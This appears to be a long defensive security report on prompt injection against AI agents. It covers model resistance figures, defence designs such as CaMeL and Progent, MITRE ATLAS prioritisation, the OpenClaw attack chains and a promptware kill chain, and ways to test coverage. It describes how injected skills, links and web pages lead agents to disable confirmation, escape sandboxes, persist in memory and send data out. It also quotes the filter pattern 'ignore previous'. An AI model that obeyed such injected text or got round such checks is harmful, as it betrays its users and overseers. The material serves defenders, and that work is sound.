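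Training a model to resist prompt injection can fail badly if the model learns only to recognise the attacks it has seen. The Meta SecAlign paper reports that attacks on its model succeeded 2% of the time in the AgentDojo benchmark. Nasr and colleagues raised that to 96%. They argue, from earlier work on image models, that training gives real protection only when it keeps producing new attacks against the model as the model learns.

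The big AI companies have made rapid progress since then. The table gives figures from their system cards, which are reports a company publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. The sources are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

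| Test | Model | Attackers' success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own automated indirect attacks, average per attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, within 15 attempts (OpenAI's card) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| 1,130 Gray Swan attacks in 28 scenarios, within 15 attempts (Anthropic's card) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
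| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Attacks on a browser agent in 129 scenarios (Anthropic's card) | Claude Opus 5 alone | 3.7% |
| | Claude Opus 5 with extra safeguards | 0% |

Both companies have since released newer models, including those described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so the table may understate how well the best current models resist prompt injection. Google has published less. According to VentureBeat, its launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but included no figures.

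The failure rate of OpenAI's models fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's own test and about threefold on Gray Swan's. The two tests count success differently, which could explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI both trains and tests its models with GPT-Red, so GPT-6 Astra may be especially good at resisting attacks in GPT-Red's style. Gray Swan's test is therefore the better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

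Customers also need the failure rate for the exact model they use. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a failure rate of nearly 3% for GPT-6 Sol, another model of the same generation as Astra.

### Why the figures don't belong in one ranking

Claude Opus 5 had a failure rate of 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra 8.5% against Gray Swan attacks with 15 attempts, but the two models faced different sets of attacks. OpenAI's set was apparently harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 27.0% in OpenAI's system card and 20.0% in Anthropic's. Sol failed ten times as often as Opus 5 in Anthropic's card and about three times as often as Astra in OpenAI's, which suggests that Opus 5 was more resistant than Astra. Confirming this would require testing both models on the same attacks.

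An attack's success also depends heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that earlier model succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had the same independent chance, the last figure would have been about 99%. The model was probably much weaker in some scenarios than in others, and repeated attempts succeeded only in the weaker ones. An average doesn't show this difference, so a company needs to know whether its own use resembles the weak scenarios.

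The setting can matter even more than the model, so a test result from one setting can mislead a customer who uses the model in another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks worked at the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

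Some results are for a model alone, and others are for a whole product. The 0% rate for Opus 5 applies to products with Auto Mode, which scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately checks risky actions before they happen. A developer who uses the model in a different product won't necessarily get the same result. The result also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, because 129 scenarios can't include everything an attacker might try.

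Tests also differ in how strong the attacker is. The filter PIGuard let through 71% of attacks in the study by Nasr and colleagues, where attackers could see how confident the filter was in each decision. It let through 28% in the study by Ma and colleagues, where attackers could see only whether an attack had worked. The choice of model can also distort a result. Without any defence, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, so even a filter that blocked nothing would have appeared highly effective.

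These percentages are most useful for comparing two versions of a model, or a model with and without a safeguard, on the same test. As TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out, they are not the chance that a company will suffer a breach. That chance also depends on how often anyone attacks the company and what its agent can reach.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

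Developers can design software so that malicious text cannot control what an agent does, rather than rely on the model to ignore it. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The other reads the outside text but has no tools and can only return values such as an amount or a date. Ordinary software then runs the program and checks where each value came from before a tool can use it.

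If a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the program has three steps: read the file, find the amount and the recipient, and make the payment. Malicious text in the file can't add a fourth step, such as emailing the user's contacts. It could still supply the attacker's account number as the recipient, so the software also has to check where each value came from.

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL's developers reported no successful injections of the kind it was designed to stop. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one, and processed nearly three times as much text. Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences, but on four of the five models it reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence. The reduction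 was much larger than the developers' figures suggest, possibly because Ma and colleagues used mainly small models, while CaMeL's developers used OpenAI's more capable o3.

These designs depend on the user saying what to do. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" is fully specified, while "Do all the tasks on my to-do list", with a link to a web page, is open-ended because the page determines the tasks. Fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time with open-ended requests, and 63.9% and 43.3% of the time with the two more specific types. Filters did little to close this gap. The adaptive attacks got past PIGuard in 54.2% of the open-ended tasks and 17.3% of the fully specified ones, because an attack on an open-ended task can look like ordinary data.

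Three of the designs that limit actions, including DRIFT, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of request. For many open-ended requests, they let the agent read but not change anything, which protects the user but often leaves the task unfinished. DRIFT, for example, cut the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Ma and colleagues helped create another of the three designs, so an independent test of it would be welcome.

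The designs have other gaps. They usually treat everything the user types as trustworthy, so they fail when a user pastes in an attacker's text. The CaMeL paper also shows that data can leak indirectly. For instance, an attacker who can see whether the agent used a particular tool learns a small piece of information. The designs protect actions, so they would have done little against the bank-details attack, which needed only a false answer.

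### Restricted permissions

Progent restricts what an agent may do by checking each tool call against a set of rules. A rule might allow the email tool to write only to addresses inside the company. An injected instruction to email a file to an outside address would then fail even if the model followed it. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires them to rebuild theirs.

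Progent's developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports an independent test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in which Progent reduced the success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, averaged over three runs. An attack written with the defence in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but the test used a weak model and a single pattern of adaptive attack.

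Ma and colleagues provide better evidence. Their adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Progent reduced the share of completed tasks by no more than seven percentage points on any model.

A deterministic check still depends on the rules it enforces. In Progent, a language model writes these rules and may revise them during a task, so an attacker who influences that model could loosen the restrictions. Fixed rules set by a person avoid this problem but need more work and suit fewer tasks. Removing a tool is simpler still, and its effect is clear without a benchmark, because an agent that cannot send email cannot leak data by email.

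### Human approval

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* calls human approval of risky actions the last line of defence. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it. The software enforces that step, so an injected instruction cannot bypass it. The user's judgement is less dependable, especially if they approve dozens of harmless requests a day.

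OpenAI measured a weaker version, in which written instructions tell the model when to stop and ask. The tests used simulated workplace software and deliberately ambiguous tasks.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All unintended outcomes, without the instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All unintended outcomes, with them | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the instructions | 38.0% | 6.8% |
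| Unauthorised transactions, with them | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The instructions helped the older model a great deal and Astra only slightly. But the tests measured the models' own mistakes, not attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt injection. A model that has started to follow an attacker's instructions may also ignore the instruction to ask for approval, so approval is safer when the software requires it. Approval is most useful for a few serious actions that the user can check, such as a payment with the recipient's name and account on the screen.

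### How do conventional mitigations compare?

Some conventional mitigations eliminate an attack technique. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection wherever developers use them properly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* gives two similar cases. Attackers used to plant code in a program's memory by sending more data than it expected, until processors and operating systems stopped running data as code. Attackers also put scripts into other people's web pages, which developers can prevent by encoding whatever visitors type so that browsers only display it. In all three cases, changing how the software handled all input helped much more than getting better at recognising malicious input.

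Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by setting the command before any untrusted input is added. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix inside the model. CaMeL comes closest by setting the agent's steps before the model reads anything untrusted. But that suits only some tasks, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads.

Many conventional defences are imperfect too. Microsoft compares its approach to protections that leave memory errors in place but make them harder to exploit. Antivirus products missed malware sent to the Ukrainian utilities, and user training doesn't stop all phishing. Phishing is probably the better comparison for prompt injection. Companies reduce phishing with filters and training, and limit the damage by restricting what one deceived employee can do.

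### Which mitigations should a team rely on?

The results favour restricting permissions first, and using fixed steps where the task allows them. Choosing a model that has done well on recent tests is a good second measure, since it reduces the number of attacks that reach those limits without blocking legitimate work. Filters and marked text come third, and a filter is worth keeping only if the team has checked how much useful content it removes.

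Some of the advantage of limits on actions over filters, marking and training may reflect easier tests. Nasr and colleagues used far more computing power and expertise against those three defenses than anyone has reported using against CaMeL or Progent. But getting past a filter gives attackers access to the agent's tools, whereas under permission rules they must still find an allowed action that does harm. A team can look for such actions in advance because the list of tools is finite, unlike the number of ways to phrase an instruction.

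Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Two filters trained on similar examples may miss the same email, while a filter and a rule about recipients are less likely to fail together. Anthropic's browser result came from a similar combination of a check on what the model reads and a check on what it does.

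## Which techniques should defenders address first?

Restricting what an agent can do is a good first measure, but a team still has to decide which of the 101 techniques in ATLAS to prioritize. ATT&CK has more than twice as many, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* calls defending against all of them impractical. A team can rank techniques in four ways, which often produce different rankings.

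| Rank by | What the team asks | What the ranking can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of real use | Has an attacker ever done this? | Attacks that nobody has noticed or reported |
| Frequency in incidents | How often do attackers do this? | Rare attacks that do great damage |
| Harm to the system | What would it cost this organisation? | How likely the attack is |
| Position on attack paths | How many attacks need this step? | Paths that the team hasn't thought of |

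Evidence of real use is the easiest criterion to apply because ATLAS already grades techniques by maturity. Cunningham and Dotter report that the ATLAS website can now filter by grade. But 45 techniques had the top grade, "realized", in July 2026, so the filter still leaves a long list. Ranking by grade can also put techniques in the wrong order for a particular system. LLM Jailbreak has a higher grade than indirect prompt injection, yet indirect injection is the greater danger to an agent that reads strangers' emails and can open customer records.

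Ranking by harm avoids this problem but requires detailed knowledge of the system. The community behind OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that connects to services such as WhatsApp and Slack, has written a *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*. Contributors propose threats, and the maintainers match each one to ATLAS and check its risk level. According to OpenClaw's *docs*, an unlikely threat with a high impact counts as medium risk. The matrix alone isn't enough to assign these levels. For example, the technique Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation could wipe a user's files on one system but do nothing on another where the agent can only read files.

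### How MITRE scores ATT&CK techniques

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense worked with Microsoft and other companies to develop a method for scoring ATT&CK techniques. According to Microsoft, the method considers prevalence (how often attackers use a technique), choke point (its position on attack paths), and actionability (the opportunity to detect or mitigate it). The partners tried the method on 22 ransomware attacks and produced a list of ten techniques to address first.

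A choke point is a technique that many attack paths need, so blocking it stops many attacks. One example is Process Injection, in which an attacker runs malicious code inside another program's process. Many techniques can lead to it, and many can follow. The Center's *Top Attack Technique Methodology* counts both, converts each count to a value between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average:

choke point score = (weight × value for techniques before) + (weight × value for techniques after)

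The two weights add up to 1. If they are equal and a count of 10 gets the full value of 1, a technique with 8 possible predecessors and 6 possible successors scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

The formula's inputs are imprecise. MITRE's analysts read incident reports and judged for themselves which techniques could come before or after each one, a method they call "highly subjective". The score also undervalues the last step of an attack, because nothing follows it. With equal weights, that step can never score above 0.5. In the bank-details attack, this would lower the payment step's score, even though a phone call to confirm the account number protects against every path that ends there.

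The other two ingredients, prevalence and actionability, are hard to measure for AI techniques. Measuring prevalence requires incident data, and very little exists. Actionability depends on the number of published detections and mitigations, and ATLAS has no detection strategies. MITRE's analysts give the example of rootkits (malware that hides its presence on a computer), which have no detections or mitigations in their sources. They argue that defenders would do better to spend their effort elsewhere. A new AI technique would get the same low score just because nobody had yet written a detection for it.

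### How thin is the record of attacks on AI?

ATT&CK users can rank techniques using years of incident data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Key Results* describes more than 1.6 million sightings from August 2021 to September 2023, each recording one or more techniques that an attacker used against a victim. The sightings cover 173 of the 201 main techniques then in the enterprise matrix. MITRE says ATT&CK also has records of 182 hacking groups and 61 campaigns.

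The companies that contributed sightings could report only what their own products detected, and a technique may appear to spread when only detection has improved. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources from 2022 and 2023 and found that 36% of techniques appeared in none of them. Account Discovery, in which an intruder looks up the accounts on a system, was among the most frequent. It does no damage by itself, so its high frequency doesn't make it the best technique to address first.

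The order also depends on where the data come from. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) reports on a ranking that Picus Labs drew from more than 1.1 million malicious files, so it can't cover phone-based techniques such as voice phishing. Google Cloud gives figures from Mandiant's investigations of real intrusions, in which attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32% of cases and by voice phishing in 11%.

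Nobody can give such percentages for attacks on AI systems. ATLAS had 42 case studies in November 2025, according to Vectra AI, but some are red-team exercises. ATT&CK has 61 campaigns, all of them real operations, as well as the sightings.

Other collections don't fill the gap. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found 40 vulnerabilities and only 10 reports on the AI Vulnerability Database's website. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, but it covers harm of every kind, including a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, and contributors fill in its classification fields inconsistently.

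### The OpenClaw investigation

Without frequency data, a team can still study how attacks combine techniques. In February, MITRE (2026) did this for four OpenClaw cases that the AI security community had reported over ten days. Security researchers discovered or staged all four.

| Date | How the attack starts | What the attacker can then do |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels are open to the internet | Read credentials from the agent's configuration, then use its chat to gain full control of the container it runs in |
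| 26 January | A "skill", or add-on, in a public registry contains a hidden malicious prompt | Run any code on the user's computer |
| 1 February | The user clicks a link to a malicious web page | Change the agent's configuration, turn off user confirmation, escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer |
| 3 February | The agent reads a web page with an indirect prompt injection | Run a script that adds instructions to future prompts, then send new commands from a remote server |

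MITRE's analysts broke each case into ATLAS techniques, joined the sequences into a graph and looked for recurring techniques. They named three: prompt injection (direct and indirect), AI Agent Tool Invocation, and Modify AI Agent Configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says the team deduced "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on".

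That description claims too much. Four cases from researchers, all involving one product, can't show which techniques adversaries rely on or are most likely to use. Attackers also may not need a technique just because it recurs. In its summary, MITRE describes the malicious link as working through a forged web request and doesn't mention prompt injection, so the link might still have worked even if the model had resisted every injection.

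All four attacks let the attacker run commands, either on the user's computer or in the agent's container. This makes command execution a better candidate for a choke point than prompt injection. A team could run the agent in a sandbox and require approval for each command, but the link attack defeated both measures by changing the agent's settings. The settings therefore need protection too. A team could, for example, store them where neither the agent nor a web page can change them.

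MITRE listed no mitigation for Modify AI Agent Configuration or for Escape to Host, the step out of the sandbox. Its table marks both "Still Under Investigation". A team that worked only on techniques with a listed mitigation would have skipped two of the most important steps in the link attack.

The method is useful despite the small sample because a graph of possible paths can show which steps they share before anyone has counted real attacks. MITRE called the investigation the first in a series, but as of early December 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* page listed no second one.

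### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues studied a larger set of 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. They call prompts that behave like malware "promptware" and divide promptware attacks into seven stages. The counts below come from their case-by-case table.

| Stage | What happens | All 36 cases | The 21 from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Malicious instructions enter the model's context through prompt injection | 36 | 21 |
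| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past its restrictions | 33 | 20 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt makes the model find out what it can reach | 1 | 0 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive in a memory or a stored document | 17 | 12 |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 | 1 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 | 8 |
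| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, runs code or causes other harm | 36 | 21 |

Brodt and colleagues call the cases "prominent" and "popular" but give no rule for choosing them. Nearly all are demonstrations by researchers, and one person, Johann Rehberger, did 12 of the 36. The list leaves out the bank-details attack on Copilot, although it includes two other attacks on workplace assistants from the same month. In one of the few cases with a real loss, in November 2024, somebody persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The counts therefore reflect what researchers have managed to do and chosen to publish, rather than how often attackers use each technique.

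The number of multi-stage attacks is also uncertain. Brodt and colleagues report at least 21 cases with four or more stages in their abstract and at least 15 in their introduction, but their table lists 22, of which 15 date from 2025–26. The figures for persistence (12 of 21) and lateral movement (8 of 21) cover all 21 cases from 2025–26, including shorter attacks. Among the 15 with four or more stages, the shares are 12 of 15 and 8 of 15. They are higher partly because of how the group is defined. Almost every case has initial access, a jailbreak and an objective, so attacks usually reach four stages by adding persistence or lateral movement.

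Persistence and lateral movement both became more common after 2024, when 5 of 12 cases had persistence and 3 had lateral movement. Researchers may have become more ambitious, or products may have gained the memories and tools that make these stages possible. Either way, a team whose agent has long-term memory should take persistence seriously. Preventing it also prevents command and control through prompts, which can't continue without persistence.

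But 9 of the 21 recent attacks reached their objective without persistence, so attacks in general don't depend on it. Only the first and last stages appear in every case. Since nobody can reliably keep malicious text from influencing a model, the last stage is usually the better place to concentrate defences. Brodt and colleagues reviewed seven defences for actions on objective, three each for lateral movement and command and control, and none for reconnaissance.

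### One step shared by three paths

Suppose a company's AI agent reads email, web pages and a shared document collection, and has tools for sending messages and managing files. The team has identified three attack paths:

| Where the malicious text is | What the agent does | The result |
|---|---|---|
| An email from outside | Emails the customer list to the attacker | Stolen data |
| A web page | Deletes a project's files | Lost work |
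| A planted document | Sends the same instructions to colleagues' agents | An attack that spreads |

A filter on incoming email affects only the first path, but all three paths need AI Agent Tool Invocation. The team could therefore affect all three by requiring a person's approval before the agent sends, changes or deletes anything while its prompt contains untrusted text.

Two controls for the same technique can stop very different attacks, so the team has to check what each one does. Limiting the email tool to addresses inside the company would also restrict tool calls, but it would stop the theft and not the deletion or messages between colleagues.

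For the first path, the illustrative probabilities are 0.5 that the email reaches the agent's prompt, 0.8 that the model follows the instruction, and 0.9 that the tool call succeeds. If the steps are independent, the whole path succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the approval rule reduces the last probability to 0.1, the result falls to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04.

On a single path, cutting any other step's chance of success by a factor of nine would help as much as restricting the tool call. The tool call matters more because all three paths share it. If each path has a 36% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who tries each once has about a 74% chance that at least one works. Blocking the email path lowers this only to 59%, while restricting the tool call lowers it to about 12%.

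### When the multiplication fails

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is the chance that a step succeeds after the earlier steps have succeeded. Teams usually test each step separately, which can give misleading results. An email that gets past the filter and gets the model to act on it probably comes from a skilled attacker, who may also know how to make a harmful request look routine. If a person approves half of these requests instead of a tenth, the path's chance of success is 0.20, five times the estimate. The same problem arises when one model both acts on the email and checks whether the tool call is safe, because the same text may defeat both steps.

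An attacker may also use an early step to remove a later defence. In the OpenClaw link attack, the attacker turned off user confirmation by changing the configuration. If an attacker could do the same here, the last probability would return to 0.9 and the path's chance of success to 0.36.

Brodt and colleagues note that attackers can skip or combine stages, and *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) also treats the stages as optional. Some stages, however, depend completely on others. Without persistence, the chance of command and control through prompts is zero, even if that stage succeeded in a separate test.

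The 0.04 figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is about 87%, though a team could reduce this by suspending the agent after a few refused requests. Calculations like these are good for comparing controls but shouldn't be reported as the company's actual risk.

### Choosing an order

A team that runs an AI agent should start with harm, because it can judge harm without incident data. It should list the few outcomes that would be most harmful, such as a stolen customer database, and draw the paths that lead to each.

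*Attack Flow* (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026) describes a MITRE tool that draws an attack as a sequence of techniques and shows where defenders could interrupt it. Since July 2026 the tool has supported ATLAS as well as ATT&CK, so a team can follow an attack from a malicious prompt to a server in one diagram. It can also suggest missing steps, using a model that MITRE trained on threat reports and detection data. But it suggests only ATT&CK techniques, so the team has to find missing AI steps itself.

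The next job is to restrict the steps that several harmful paths share. MITRE Engenuity's *Purple Teaming with Attack Flow* recommends concentrating on these choke points and on the start of an attack. Choke points are the better focus for AI agents, because many attacks on agents start with an injection that the team can't reliably prevent. Tool calls will often be the first to restrict, followed by the agent's settings and memory. For an assistant that only answers questions, the shared step may happen outside the software, like the payment in the bank-details attack.

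Maturity grades are most useful for choosing between techniques that would do similar harm. A realized technique should normally come before a demonstrated one, unless the demonstration used the same product as the team. The team can use frequency data to prioritize problems in the conventional parts of the system, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. It should redraw the paths whenever the agent gains a tool or a new source of text, since either can turn a harmless injection into a serious one.

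## How can a team test whether a technique is covered?

Once a team has put controls in place, it needs to know whether they work. In conventional security, teams often track this by colouring the matrix. A cell is green if the team has a working detection or mitigation for the technique, yellow if the defence is partial, and red if there is none. The colours are easy to read, but they don't show how the team decided on them.

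Emulating attacks gives a team a better basis for colouring the matrix. Atomic Red Team, from the security company Red Canary, is a collection of short scripts that each imitate one ATT&CK technique. Caldera, an open-source tool, lets defenders attack their own networks as real hackers would, according to MITRE. The team runs a technique, checks whether anything blocked it or raised an alert, fixes any gap and runs it again.

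The programme for MITRE's October 2025 conference, *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, describes a live demonstration by Hieu Tran of FPT Software. An attacker steals data from a test cloud account with AzCopy, Microsoft's tool for copying files. Detection rules fire, and the map changes from red to green. Tran also offered a template that rejects changes to a team's code if they would reopen a gap.

Such a test shows that the defence caught one procedure, but an attacker can copy cloud data without AzCopy. At the same conference, Billy Purnell of Lloyds Banking Group argued that teams should base tests on procedures, because technique labels are too broad to show whether a control works.

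### What product coverage meant in 2022

Security companies advertise how much of ATT&CK their products cover. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined the detection rules of three commercial products from October 2022. Each rule is labeled with the techniques it should detect, and a technique counted as covered if at least one rule had its label.

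| Product | Labelled rules | Share of ATT&CK's 191 techniques covered | Share covered by high-risk rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk score |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |

The risk score combines how likely an alert is to be a real attack with how much damage the attack could do. Analysts tend to leave low-scoring alerts until last, so a busy team might ignore the rules that provided about half of the coverage at Splunk and Elastic. Carbon Black rated its rules only by severity. When the researchers counted only its severe rules, its coverage fell less, to 46%. Sigma, a free rule set written by volunteers, covered 79% of techniques.

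Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three commercial products. Virkud and colleagues read MITRE's descriptions to find out why. There was no effective way to detect 21 of the techniques, and MITRE had warned of this for 14. Others take place where the products can't monitor, such as when an attacker studies a company's social media. A vendor could cover many of these techniques only with rules that raise constant false alarms, so leaving a cell of the matrix empty can be a sensible decision.

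The products also labelled the same threats differently. At least two products had rules for each of 37 threats, which included malware, hacking groups and software flaws. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one threat.

This overstates the disagreement somewhat, because two vendors may detect different parts of what a hacking group does. But some rules would fire on the same event. For example, Elastic and Splunk both had rules for certain uses of nslookup, a command that finds internet addresses. Elastic labelled this as a technique for controlling a compromised computer and Splunk labelled it as one for stealing data, so a customer who ran the same test on both products would have marked different cells as covered.

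Virkud and colleagues read the rules but did not run attacks, so their figures can't show which product would have stopped more attacks. The products and the matrix have also changed since 2022, but the labelling problems remain. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that 348 of the 3,110 rules in Sigma's main set named a tactic but no technique. On 29 April 2026, Sigma's maintainers relabelled the rules for version 19 of ATT&CK, which split Defense Evasion in two. A chart of coverage by tactic would have changed that day even if the rules detected the same attacks as before.

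*Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) used language models to judge which techniques appear in public recordings of network attacks. The models often split two against two, for example over whether web traffic was an attacker's control channel or stolen data leaving the network. The paper excluded 12 techniques, 17.6% of its list, because of such disagreements.

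MITRE is still working out what it means to have "coverage" of a technique. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) lists this among the research questions for 2026. MITRE already advises users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique. But a company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers took 90% coverage to mean 90% secure.

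### Why one blocked prompt proves so little

A conventional test script usually does the same thing each time. With a language model, the result can change between runs, wordings of the same attack, and model versions.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the first of these in early tests on a Claude model from October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average when the testers tried each once, and 80% when they tried each 25 times. In both cases, success rates varied widely between tasks.

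Test results also depend on how the attacks are worded. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a filter that looked for eight text patterns, such as "ignore previous". The filter stopped every jailbreak in a fixed test set. When a language model reworded a larger set of attacks, the share it blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 for attempts to extract the system prompt. The targets were simple programs imitating a chatbot, so the drop could be larger or smaller in a real product.

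A new model version can also make an old test misleading. The Claude model that CAISI tested resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for the new version, and the success rate rose from 11% for the best old attack to 81% for the best new one. A team that reused its old test set after the update would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

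A test can pass for the wrong reason. One of Maiorano's targets appeared to prevent leaks of sensitive data, although it had no control for that purpose. Its limit on requests per second stopped the test before the step that would have leaked the data. An attacker who paused between requests might have reached that step. Testers should therefore find out which control stopped an attack before they count the technique as covered.

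### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a team sends its agent 100 malicious emails and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 3%. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.03. This value is called the 95% upper bound because, at any higher rate, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. For 30 or more trials without a success, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

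An attacker can also try 100 times. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 95%. A team could therefore block every attack in its test even though an attacker who keeps trying is very likely to get through.

| Trials, all blocked | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance, at that rate, of a success within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
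| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

To get the last figure below 5%, the team would need about 5,800 trials without a success. That may be practical for an automated test on a simulated mailbox, but not if a person has to approve each action.

The calculation assumes independent trials, which are hard to achieve. If the team runs each of 10 wordings 10 times, and each wording either always works or never does, the 100 trials give no more information than 10, and the upper bound rises from 3% to 26%. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends running each attack many times without any chat history and calculating its success rate separately. The team can then see whether one wording works often or many work occasionally.

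The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test, so the test should include some that a tester has adapted to the defence.

A team can test a rule that ordinary software enforces by calling that software directly. If an agent's email tool should refuse outside addresses, the team can call the tool with such an address, without having to persuade the model first. The team can then try other routes, such as a calendar invitation or a shared link. Repeating prompts is a poor way to test this kind of control because rewording an attack doesn't affect it. Maiorano's rewordings also had no effect on the limits on requests and length.

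### Which tools can run the tests?

MITRE has offered some emulation for AI since early 2023, when it released two Caldera plugins called Arsenal and Almanac. According to MITRE, the plugins added ATLAS techniques and profiles of attackers who target AI systems. The original plugins can't have covered ATLAS's entries on large language models, because they were released before ATLAS had any.

Cunningham and Dotter wrote in May 2026 that MITRE and its partners had developed playbooks for prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The playbooks use Ansible, a program that sets up and runs software automatically, and let the tester choose which model to attack. MITRE planned to publish the code on GitHub and add new plugins to Caldera. As of early December 2026, it appears to have announced neither release, so a team that wants to test now needs other tools.

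*InjectLab* (Howard, 2025) applies Atomic Red Team's approach to attacks on language models. Each of its 19 techniques has a short file containing an attack prompt and examples of a safe and an unsafe answer. The program copies the prompt to the clipboard, and the tester pastes it into a chatbot. This is good for teaching, but a single prompt per technique is far too little to justify marking that technique as covered.

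Promptfoo, a testing program, can generate and run many attacks automatically. Its documentation lists checks for 15 of the 16 ATLAS tactics and marks AI Model Access as a gap. But a check under a tactic doesn't necessarily test the techniques that MITRE lists there. For Resource Development, Promptfoo checks whether the model will help with cybercrime, illegal drugs or weapons. In ATLAS, that tactic covers how attackers prepare, for example by refining a prompt on their own copy of a product. A chatbot could pass all of Promptfoo's checks for the tactic without making that preparation harder.

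*BlackIce* (2025) packages several AI testing tools so that they run together, and maps their capabilities to ATLAS. One of them, PyRIT, lets testers choose and combine the target, attack method, rewording and scoring. PyRIT takes more skill to use than a ready-made test, but it suits a team that wants attacks tailored to its own agent.

Public test sets leave large gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks from 932 papers into a grid of 24 cells by the attacker's target and the type of method. Three well-known test sets, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together covered at most 6 cells. None tested attacks that disrupt a service, so a team worried about Cost Harvesting, in which an attacker runs up the bill, would need to write its own tests.

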